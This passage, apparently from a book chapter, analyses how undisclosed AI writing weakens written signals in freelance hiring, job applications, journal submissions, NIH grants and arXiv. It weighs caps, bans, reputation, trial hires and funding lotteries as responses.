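Interviewers can ask only a few candidates to explain their work, and many employers have used written applications to choose those few. The simplest way to remove the payoff from a chatbot's cover letter is to ignore cover letters. In the deterrence formula, this cuts the gain from hidden use (g) to zero, and nobody has to prove who wrote what. But the employer also loses what it used to learn about applicants from the letters. One freelance marketplace keeps records detailed enough to estimate how much employers learned from them.

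### What a tailored proposal was worth

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Using it broke no rule, but employers could not see who had used it, so they faced the same problem as with undisclosed use.

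Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal against the job post on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no tailoring points if the worker had sent almost the same text elsewhere. The final score ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores differed from human readers' scores no more than the readers' scores differed from each other.

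Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored 5.2 for tailoring, and workers typically spent about a minute and a half on the job post and proposal together. The same worker scored higher on applications that took longer. Among the applications employers had probably looked at, one standard deviation more tailoring (about 2.8 points) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The time those workers had spent applying accounted for much of that link.

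By spring 2024 the average tailoring score had risen to 7.5, and proposals written with the platform's button averaged 11.9. Employers now valued an extra standard deviation of tailoring only as much as a $14.85 cut in the bid. Scores had also spread out, and a standard deviation now covered about 4.5 points. The value of each point had therefore fallen even more sharply, from roughly $9 to $3. Employers still paid a little for tailoring, but it no longer predicted a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert had only 1,659 hires from this period, compared with 8,185 before, but that was enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

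### A simulated market without proposals

To estimate who loses when proposals stop counting, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market. Workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job, and each chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find that effort easier, as in Spence's example. Employers see the bid, the proposal and public facts such as the worker's reputation, and choose whoever offers the best value. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals and let workers compete on price.

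In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Public facts about workers help little, since they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Price competition also favours less able workers, because more able workers tend to have higher costs. Able workers with the highest costs lose most, getting 24% fewer jobs.

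Employers get less able workers but pay them about 5% less, and on balance they come out slightly ahead. Employers in such a market would have little reason of their own to look for a better signal. Workers' total surplus, the gap between their pay and the least they would accept, falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals.

The 19% comes from a simulation, not from a measured fall in the quality of hires. The simulation treats writing as effortless and wholly uninformative, whereas employers in 2024 still put some value on tailoring. It also keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, although the average number of applications per job later rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and the effort they put into proposals rather than measuring it directly, so the simulation was bound to show able workers losing when proposals disappeared.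 They acknowledge that the direction was predictable and present the size as the finding. The link between effort and five-star ratings somewhat supports their estimate of ability.

The simulation can also be used to estimate the most that policing could achieve here. A ban on AI proposals that worked perfectly and cost nothing to enforce would preserve the old market, whose total surplus was about 1% higher. This would make little difference to most employers but a noticeable one to the ablest workers.

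### A second study of the same platform

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the platform's button using 5 million proposals for programming and internet marketing jobs. They compared workers whose membership included the button with workers whose membership did not, before and after its launch. They measured tailoring by keyword overlap between the proposal and the job post.

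Using the button made proposals much more tailored and raised the chance that an employer would contact the worker by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though the increase in contacts was only weakly significant and faded after two months. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51%, and its correlation with job offers fell by 79%. So two teams with different measures of tailoring and different samples of jobs found that employers came to rely on tailoring much less.

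Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled. That is consistent with the simulation, where the hiring rate falls by only 1.5%, but their finding doesn't show whether employers hired less able people.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether AI made proposals more alike, but they can both be right. Cui and colleagues found that the weakest writers gained twice as much from the AI button as the best, which narrowed the gap between them. Galdin and Silbert found that scores became more varied. Only a minority of proposals came from the button, so the market contained very tailored AI proposals alongside the old boilerplate. A high score often showed only that the worker had used AI.

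The two studies also reached different results on effort. Among proposals that came from the button, Galdin and Silbert found that workers who spent longer got lower tailoring scores. Cui and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.31-percentage-point increase in the chance of an offer, which is about half the average offer rate for such proposals. Perhaps workers who edited the draft replaced phrases that echoed the job post with details about themselves, which employers liked but the tailoring scores didn't measure.

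The effort workers put into their applications still predicted five-star ratings after AI arrived, but employers could no longer infer that effort from how well an application was tailored. A platform could show employers how long each worker had spent on an application, but workers would soon learn to inflate that time by leaving the page open.

### When AI blurs differences and when it sharpens them

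Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, worked out when AI should make applicants harder to judge. In their model, the quality of a written pitch is

effort + expertise + AI boost + noise,

and the reader wants to know only the expertise. What matters most is whether experts or novices get the bigger boost. Suppose a novice's pitch would score 4 without AI and an expert's 8. If AI adds 4 points to the novice's and 1 to the expert's, they score 8 and 9, and a little noise is enough to hide the difference. If it adds 1 to the novice's and 3 to the expert's, they score 5 and 11, and the reader can tell them apart more easily than before.

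Cowgill and colleagues proved that AI makes readers' judgments more accurate only if the boost it gives writers is strongly related to their expertise, in either direction. A slight advantage for experts isn't enough, because AI also helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise. If novices gained so much that their pitches overtook the experts', a reader who knew this could treat polish as a sign of a novice.

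In one experiment, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by 6% to 9%. Novices gained slightly more than experts overall, although chance could explain the difference. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more and evaluators judged them more accurately, probably because AI let those experts express knowledge they had struggled to convey in English.

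An increase of 4% to 9% in errors is much milder than the effect on Freelancer.com, where a point of tailoring lost about two-thirds of its value. A proposal written in two minutes may have shown little except effort, which the button made unnecessary, while the pitches in the experiment could also show what the writer knew. The evaluators also knew whether the writers had access to AI, as Cui and colleagues point out, whereas employers on the platform had to guess.

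In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Cowgill also suggested that many tests have a maximum that too many people can nearly reach, so AI mostly helps weaker candidates. A test with more room at the top might instead let the most talented stand out when they use AI. Hume's first take-home test at Anthropic had that room until Claude improved enough to use it up.

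### Recruiters who know which letters had help

In *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for graduate jobs at four large companies. Only some could use ChatGPT 3.5. The companies' recruiters, who did not know this, rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher but were not significantly more likely to want to interview the writers. ChatGPT had mainly improved the openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. ChatGPT also removed more than a third of the grammatical errors but made the text harder to read by using longer words.

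These recruiters gave applicants little advantage for using AI, without detecting its use. But the model was weak by current standards, and a better one might write more convincingly about why an applicant wants to work at a bank.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. One group knew exactly which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help, another knew only that some had, and a third knew nothing about it. Recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Compared with recruiters who were guessing, those who knew did not give the AI-assisted letters lower marks, but they gave the unaided letters higher ones, especially the strongest. In the trust experiments described earlier, disclosure lowered people's standing directly. The result for an applicant here is much the same, because raising one candidate's rank lowers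 another's.

This evidence is weaker than the sample of 401 recruiters suggests, because they all judged the same 12 letters. The strongest third contained only two letters written with ChatGPT and two without. Recruiters who knew nothing about AI use also preferred the two written without ChatGPT, which may have been better letters.

If recruiters do prefer writing done without AI, good writers who work unaided lose a reward when recruiters cannot identify them. A "written without AI" label would restore that reward only if someone could check it, since every applicant would want one. An employer could instead ask candidates to write under supervision.

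Using a chatbot to read applications could bring the payoff back. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher scores to those it had helped write, without being told which they were. An applicant who hides AI use might gain nothing from a human recruiter but get past an automated screen.

### Records, references and paid trials

Employers on Freelancer.com responded by relying more on workers' records. The platform gives each worker a reputation score based mostly on past jobs and reviews. Employers do not see the score, but they see much of what goes into it. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between this score and being contacted rose by 5% after the button arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimate a larger shift.

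| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star rating with more tailoring | About 4 points | About 1 point, not significant |
| Extra chance of a five-star rating with more reputation | About 8 points | About 7 points |

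The last two rows are rough calculations from their regressions, also for one standard deviation. They suggest that reputation was the better predictor of performance even before AI, and that it has kept most of its predictive power. A chatbot cannot write a reputation, because it comes from jobs that clients paid for and rated.

In the later period, 84% of the workers who applied for jobs had never won one. They had no record to show, and a proposal had been one of the few ways they could compete with workers who had one. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation predicts who will finish a job well, but in Galdin and Silbert's model it explains little of the ability that workers used to show by tailoring a proposal to the task.

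Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which would let newcomers show what they can do. They estimate that employers value one standard deviation of ability at about $52. If an employer has two applicants who look equally good and charge the same, and ability follows a bell curve, choosing the better one instead of picking at random is worth about $29 on average. Paying each of them to do the first quarter of a $108 job costs $27 more than hiring one person outright, because only the winner's quarter counts toward the finished work. Even a trial that revealed ability perfectly would therefore barely break even. It would pay much better in a longer job, where the trial is a smaller share of the work.

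None of these studies ran such trials, so we can only guess how well trials predict performance. The evidence for work samples is only slightly stronger, because Hume's account of Anthropic's tests describes encouraging cases but includes no measure of how well scores predicted performance.

Interviews may be cheaper to provide if an AI conducts them. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study of 70,000 applicants in which interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work than interviews by human recruiters. The additional hires were not necessarily better, and applicants interviewed by computer at home can consult another chatbot. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI interviews may be most informative for early-career technical jobs, where applicants lack a long record and résumés reveal little.

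References avoid the problem of authorship. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, argues that a recommendation stays valuable even if AI helps write it, because the person who signs it risks their own reputation. That makes sense when the employer knows the referee or is likely to deal with them again. References do little for a freelancer in another country, or for a student whose professors barely know them.

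### Do journals already refuse to reward AI prose?

A journal cannot stop reading manuscripts the way an employer can stop reading letters, but its editors can reject the bad ones, as Munger recommends. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* since January 2021 and compared the abstracts' Pangram scores with what happened to the papers. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

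| Pangram's AI score for the abstract | Submissions | Rejected before review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably did not recognise the text as AI-generated but judged the papers to be weak. Light use of AI brought no disadvantage. The vast majority of published articles had abstracts that scored under 15%.

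When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author with more and less AI, the difference in outcomes was no longer significant, so the table does not show that AI writing harms a paper's chances. Editors may have rejected papers by heavy AI users even without the AI. If so, editors are rejecting weak papers, and AI prose happens to be common among them.

Authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries might have gained most from better English, but their papers were no more likely to pass editors' initial screening when they used AI. This doesn't contradict Cowgill and colleagues, who measured how accurately evaluators judged people, not how favourably. AI could help the strongest of these authors without raising the group's average.

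Reviewers also use AI, and more than 30% of recent reviews at the journal showed some sign of it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with more AI text were much harder to read and paid more attention to theory and less to data. These reviews did not noticeably affect decisions, probably because editors ignored them or relied on the human ones. But the reviewer still saved time, even if the editor ignored the review.

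Rejecting bad papers also takes the journal a lot of work. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. The number of deputy editors, who screen papers first, rose from six to eleven, and some now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The number of active senior editors doubled to about 60. All are volunteers. Rejected authors can also submit elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues found 1.9% of the rejected papers with the highest AI scores in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, so it shows that such papers can be published elsewhere but not how easily.

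Universities help create the demand for publications. After a 2005 ranking began counting articles in a set of prestigious journals, some business schools published much more in them. After ChatGPT's release, these schools increased their submissions containing AI text more than comparable schools that had responded less to the ranking. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy, but the pattern is consistent with authors wanting more publications and using AI to produce manuscripts faster.

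A low success rate may not deter such authors. Suppose the rates in the table are each manuscript's chances of an invitation to revise, so that a paper with little AI writing has an 11.9% chance and one with an AI score over 70% has a 3.2% chance. An author who can produce four of the AI papers in the time it takes to write one paper without AI has about a 12% chance of at least one invitation, about the same as with the single paper. An author who can produce eight has about a 23% chance, and the editors have to screen all eight.

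## Limiting entries and shrinking the reward

An author who submits eight AI-written manuscripts gains from the volume only because the journal will screen all eight. If *Organization Science* allowed each author two submissions a year, this author's chance of at least one invitation to revise would fall from about 23% to about 6%, half the chance for a single paper written without AI. The author could still send the other six to rival journals. A funder that dominates its field can limit entries more effectively, because applicants have fewer other places to apply. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced such a limit in 2025.

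### Six applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The limit, which took effect on 25 September 2025, covers new, renewed, resubmitted and revised applications but not training or conference grants.

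The same notice bans proposals that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are. NIH said it would keep using the latest technology to detect them. If it finds such AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the government's Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

The policy therefore uses both strategies. NIH can enforce the cap by counting applications, but to enforce the ban, someone has to prove how an applicant wrote a proposal. NIH accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application, and the notice doesn't define "substantially". Detectors are least reliable on polished text, so they could mistake an applicant who asked a chatbot to tidy the prose for one who asked it to write the research plan.

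Universities have added their own checks. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires principal investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the proposal. The certificate removes the excuse of not knowing the rule, though it doesn't make detection more likely. An investigator who breaks the rule and signs anyway has made a false statement, which is easier to punish than an ambiguous paragraph.

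NIH has said little about how often it enforces the ban. In a reminder to researchers, NIH (2026) said it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools and listed examples of possible misconduct, such as inventing references or passing off AI-generated data as measurements. It also said it did not plan to raise concerns about responsible use. It did not say how many applications it had rejected or grants it had terminated, so applicants have almost no information for estimating their risk of being caught.

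### What a cap removes and what it leaves

Suppose an investigator has time to write three good proposals a year without AI, each with a 20% chance of funding, roughly the rate NIH applicants faced until recently. A chatbot could produce 40 weak proposals with a 5% chance each, or help write a smaller number of careful ones.

| What the investigator sends | Chance of funding for each | Expected awards a year |
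|---|---|---|
| 3 proposals written without AI | 20% | 0.6 |
| 40 mass-produced proposals, no cap | 5% | 2.0 |
| 6 mass-produced proposals, under the cap | 5% | 0.3 |
| 6 careful proposals with AI help, under the cap | 20% | 1.2 |
| The same 6, if AI polish adds 4 points | 24% | 1.44 |

Flooding the agency with proposals more than triples the investigator's expected awards without a cap, but halves them with one. But an investigator who uses AI to write six proposals in the time three used to take still doubles the expected return, and any polish that makes a single proposal more persuasive helps as much as before. Under a cap, a weak proposal also uses up a place that a better one could have had.

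The 4 points in the last row come from the best evidence on AI in grant proposals. News reports summarised that evidence as showing that AI-assisted proposals win more and innovate less. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained confidential records from two large American universities of every proposal they sent to NIH (about 4,100) and the National Science Foundation (about 1,600) with start dates from 2021 to 2025. These records include unfunded proposals, which are needed to calculate a success rate but are rarely available to researchers. The team also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards from the two agencies.

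To measure AI use, the researchers compared the words in 2021 abstracts with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, then estimated the share of sentences in each later abstract that an AI had modified. For most abstracts, the estimated share was either near zero or around 10% to 15%. The researchers then compared proposals by the same investigator, so that differences in skill between grant writers would not distort the result.

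Proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to receive NIH funding than those at the 25th percentile. At the National Science Foundation, there was no significant difference. NIH-funded projects with more AI use in their abstracts also produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

The "innovate less" half rests on a measure of distinctiveness. Qian and colleagues calculated how far each abstract's content lay from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the results. Among funded awards, high AI use was associated with a drop of about 4 percentiles at NIH and 5 at the National Science Foundation. AI tends to make prose sound alike, which might have caused the drop, so they had a model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science. The rewritten versions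 scored almost exactly the same as the originals, which suggests that the ideas had changed and not just the wording.

A proposal can resemble recently funded work and still be original, though, and a shift of 4 places in 100 is small. Investigators may also use AI for their safer proposals, which would have been less distinctive and easier to fund anyway. Comparing proposals by the same investigator cannot rule this out, and the researchers describe their results as correlations.

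For NIH's policy, the share of each abstract that AI touched matters as much as the 4-point advantage. An abstract in which AI touched an eighth of the sentences is probably not "substantially developed by AI", so much of the advantage may go to applicants who break no rule. The proposals also predate the cap of six applications. If the advantage is real, the cap does not reduce it, and the ban reduces it only slightly.

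### Record applications under the cap

The cap first applied to proposals for the January 2026 meeting of NIH's advisory councils, which give final advice on funding. In the next round, for May, NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications. By September it had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, with some small-business deadlines still to come, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

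A limit that few people reach cannot reduce the total by much. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reported that only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 13 of 1,000 applicants send ten proposals each and the other 987 average 1.5, a cap of six removes 52 of about 1,610 proposals, or 3%. If the others' average then rises to 1.6, they add 99 proposals, nearly twice as many as the cap removed.

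Researchers had reasons to apply more often that had nothing to do with chatbots. The number who won an R01, NIH's standard research grant, fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in fiscal 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news item from AONL, an association of nursing leaders. Established investigators' funding rate fell from 27% to 20%. Both figures dropped by about a quarter, so the rate fell mostly because there were fewer awards and only slightly because there were more applicants. The main cause was a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once, which leaves less money for new grants. Awards fell again in fiscal 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from AAMC, the association of American medical colleges.

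In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger and NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20%, and describes a "barrage" of well-scored proposals coming back after missing out on funding. If results are independent, an investigator who sends six proposals has a 74% chance of winning at least one grant at a 20% success rate, but a 57% chance at 13%. The average number of proposals per award rises from 5 to 7.7, which is more than the cap allows in a year. An investigator who used to send two proposals now has good reason to send four, with or without AI.

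AI probably contributed as well, but nobody can yet say how much. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, reach that conclusion about funders in general in a *Nature* article described in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. NIH's record therefore doesn't show that the cap failed at its narrower aim of stopping people from filing 40 applications at once. Judging that would require NIH to publish how many investigators now reach the limit.

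The surge in applications has also changed how NIH reviews all proposals. Review panels now discuss 30% to 35% of proposals in most meetings, instead of about half. Those in the middle third can still win funding without discussion, and applicants get a shorter summary of the panel's views. NIH adopted these measures after a government shutdown in autumn 2025 canceled many review meetings, and has kept them because of the number of applications.

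NIH's way of counting applications may also let some people get around the limit. An application counts against everyone named on it as a principal investigator, but not against co-investigators, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo to its research administrators. Five colleagues who are all principal investigators on every proposal can submit six a year between them. If each is instead the sole principal investigator on six proposals and a co-investigator on the others', they can submit 30.

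### Reviewers who use AI

A cap on applications does not address reviewers' use of AI. Since 2023, NIH has prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques, largely to protect confidentiality. A reviewer who uploads a proposal to a chatbot discloses someone's unpublished ideas to the company that runs it, which is harmful even if the resulting critique is excellent.

NIH's ban on reviewers using AI relies on policing alone, and the temptation to break it has grown. Each NIH application gets written critiques from three reviewers, so the 33,640 applications in the May 2026 round needed about 101,000 critiques. If NIH's reviewers ignored their ban as often as the cancer journals' reviewers appeared to ignore theirs in 2024, around 4,800 of those critiques would contain AI text. That is a guess by analogy, because NIH's notices include no count of reviewers caught breaking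 the rule.

ICML's trap would suit NIH better than a detector would. Because its rule is a total ban, NIH would not have to distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, and it could plant random phrases in the copies it sends to reviewers. The trap would still miss anyone who rewrote the AI's output. NIH would also have to be willing to lose reviewers when it has more proposals to review than ever.

Redesign helps less with reviewers than with applicants. NIH could reduce the benefit of hidden AI use by asking for less writing, since a reviewer who only has to list the main strengths and weaknesses saves little time by using a chatbot. It has already shortened the panel summaries, but not the critiques.

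### Two papers a month

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, needs to protect its volunteers' time rather than grant money. The volunteers check that each submission is genuine research. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three in the queue at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the rule as a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its own tools. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

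arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report it and the paper meets the usual standards. It objects to thin papers and to single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, is quoted by the technology news site 404 Media as saying that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). A cap on submissions suits this problem because it most restricts those who submit the most.

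In the year before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. The bans are a form of policing, but they target careless work more than undisclosed AI use.

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, 4% above September. One month is weak evidence, because submissions follow the academic calendar and might have risen faster without the limit. Still, the way the rule works may explain why the total did not fall.

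arXiv's limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting to get around it. A group of five can post ten papers a month, or 120 a year, with all five names on every one. NIH's rule is harder to evade because it applies to each named leader. arXiv could copy it, but many physics papers have hundreds of authors, and counting each paper against every author would stop a large experiment from publishing.

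The cap also restricts people whose work nobody objects to. Avasthi (2026), in a post that opens by disclosing that Claude helped to organise it, accuses arXiv of letting the supply of volunteers decide how much science enters the record. Avasthi argues that a researcher with automated experiments can now get from a question to a result in days, and that people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Avasthi also dislikes that rejected submissions count towards the limit.

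That last feature makes the cap useful, since an author who could resubmit freely after each rejection would have no reason to hold back weak papers. Avasthi's wider objection is harder to answer. A cap spares moderators from having to tell good papers from bad, but it therefore treats the twentieth good paper from a productive laboratory the same as the twentieth bad one from a chatbot. The fairest defence of the cap is that moderators are short of time now, and that a queue delays the good papers too.

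### Drawing lots above a quality line

Caps on entries don't make each entry less polished, and that polish makes it hard for reviewers to choose. Rees and Wilsdon expect that reviewers could soon face so many good applications that their choices will be largely arbitrary. Some funders have reasoned that an arbitrary choice may as well be random. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from those.

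Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can pay for 10. Reviewers judge the best 40 good enough to fund. An ordinary competition would fund the top 10, while a lottery among those 40 would give each a 25% chance.

| Proposal | Chance under ranking | Chance under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 15th, and 8th after AI polish | 0%, then 100% | 25%, then 25% |
| Ranked 45th, and 35th after AI polish | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 25% |
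| Ranked 3rd without any AI | 100% | 25% |

The lottery removes the gain from polish for the proposal in the first row. It creates a gain for the one in the second row, because polish now makes a difference at 40th place instead of 10th, but that gain is only a quarter as large. In the earlier example of the deterrence formula, with a 5% chance of being caught, hidden use stopped being worthwhile once the gain fell from 10 to below 5. A quarter of 10 is 2.5, so honesty would now be the better choice even for applicants near the line.

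A lottery encourages applicants to submit more proposals. Six proposals that would each finish around 30th win nothing under ranking, but as six of the 40 tickets in a draw they have an 85% chance of winning at least one grant. Mass production becomes worthwhile again if a chatbot can write proposals good enough to enter the draw, so a funder that draws lots also needs to cap entries.

The third row shows the main objection, which is that the best work loses three-quarters of its reward. A scientist whose proposal is already over the line has no incentive to spend another month improving it, whether on style or on a better experiment. A funder can soften this by paying for the top five outright and drawing the other five from the remaining 35, each of which then has a 14% chance. But then polish that lifts a proposal into the top five raises its chance of funding by 86 percentage points.

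How much merit a lottery sacrifices depends on how well reviewers can rank the proposals. If they can't reliably tell the 3rd from the 30th, the ranking was already arbitrary and rewarded fluent writing. NIH's experience offers some evidence that reviewers can't make such distinctions near the top of the list. DrugMonkey reports that in fiscal 2025 NIH funded virtually everything only down to about the 4th percentile, compared with about the 9th in earlier years, and passed over many proposals with scores nearly as good. NIH officials now choose among those proposals at their discretion, so they can use knowledge that a draw would ignore, but they can also show favouritism, which a draw would prevent.

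The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of 126 applicants published in 2020, about 63% thought a draw was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant, and people who had won were more supportive than people who had lost. Most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This suggests that a draw may not stop people from polishing, which would make sense if applicants were unsure of meeting the standard for entering it. The respondents chose whether to reply, and all of them had applied before ChatGPT existed, so the survey can't show how a lottery affects hidden AI use.

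### Cancelling a cheat's advantage during the game

Unlike a funder, a video game's maker controls the contest while it is going on, so it can take away a cheat's advantage without stopping the match. In 2022 Activision, which publishes the shooting game *Call of Duty*, introduced a measure of this kind called Damage Shield. When the server detects a player using a program that aims for them or tampers with the game in other ways, it can stop that player's shots from doing critical damage to others. The cheat keeps playing at a disadvantage while Activision collects information about the software.

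Weakening a cheater's shots removes the payoff directly, but it still depends on detection, because the server has to identify the cheaters first. It does make mistakes less harmful. An honest player wrongly identified as a cheater has a miserable match instead of losing everything in a closed account. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence, just as Mills could act on an uncertain detector because the response was only a conversation.

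Essays and grant proposals have no equivalent, since a marker could discount a chatbot's sentences only by knowing which ones they were, and that proof is hard to get. Chess has one in principle, because a site could match players it suspected of using an engine only with each other, so that they won no points from honest players.

Makers can also remove the prize, but most Chess.com games already offer only rating points, and the site's many account closures suggest that some people will cheat even for those. Removing ratings too would leave honest players with little to compete for.
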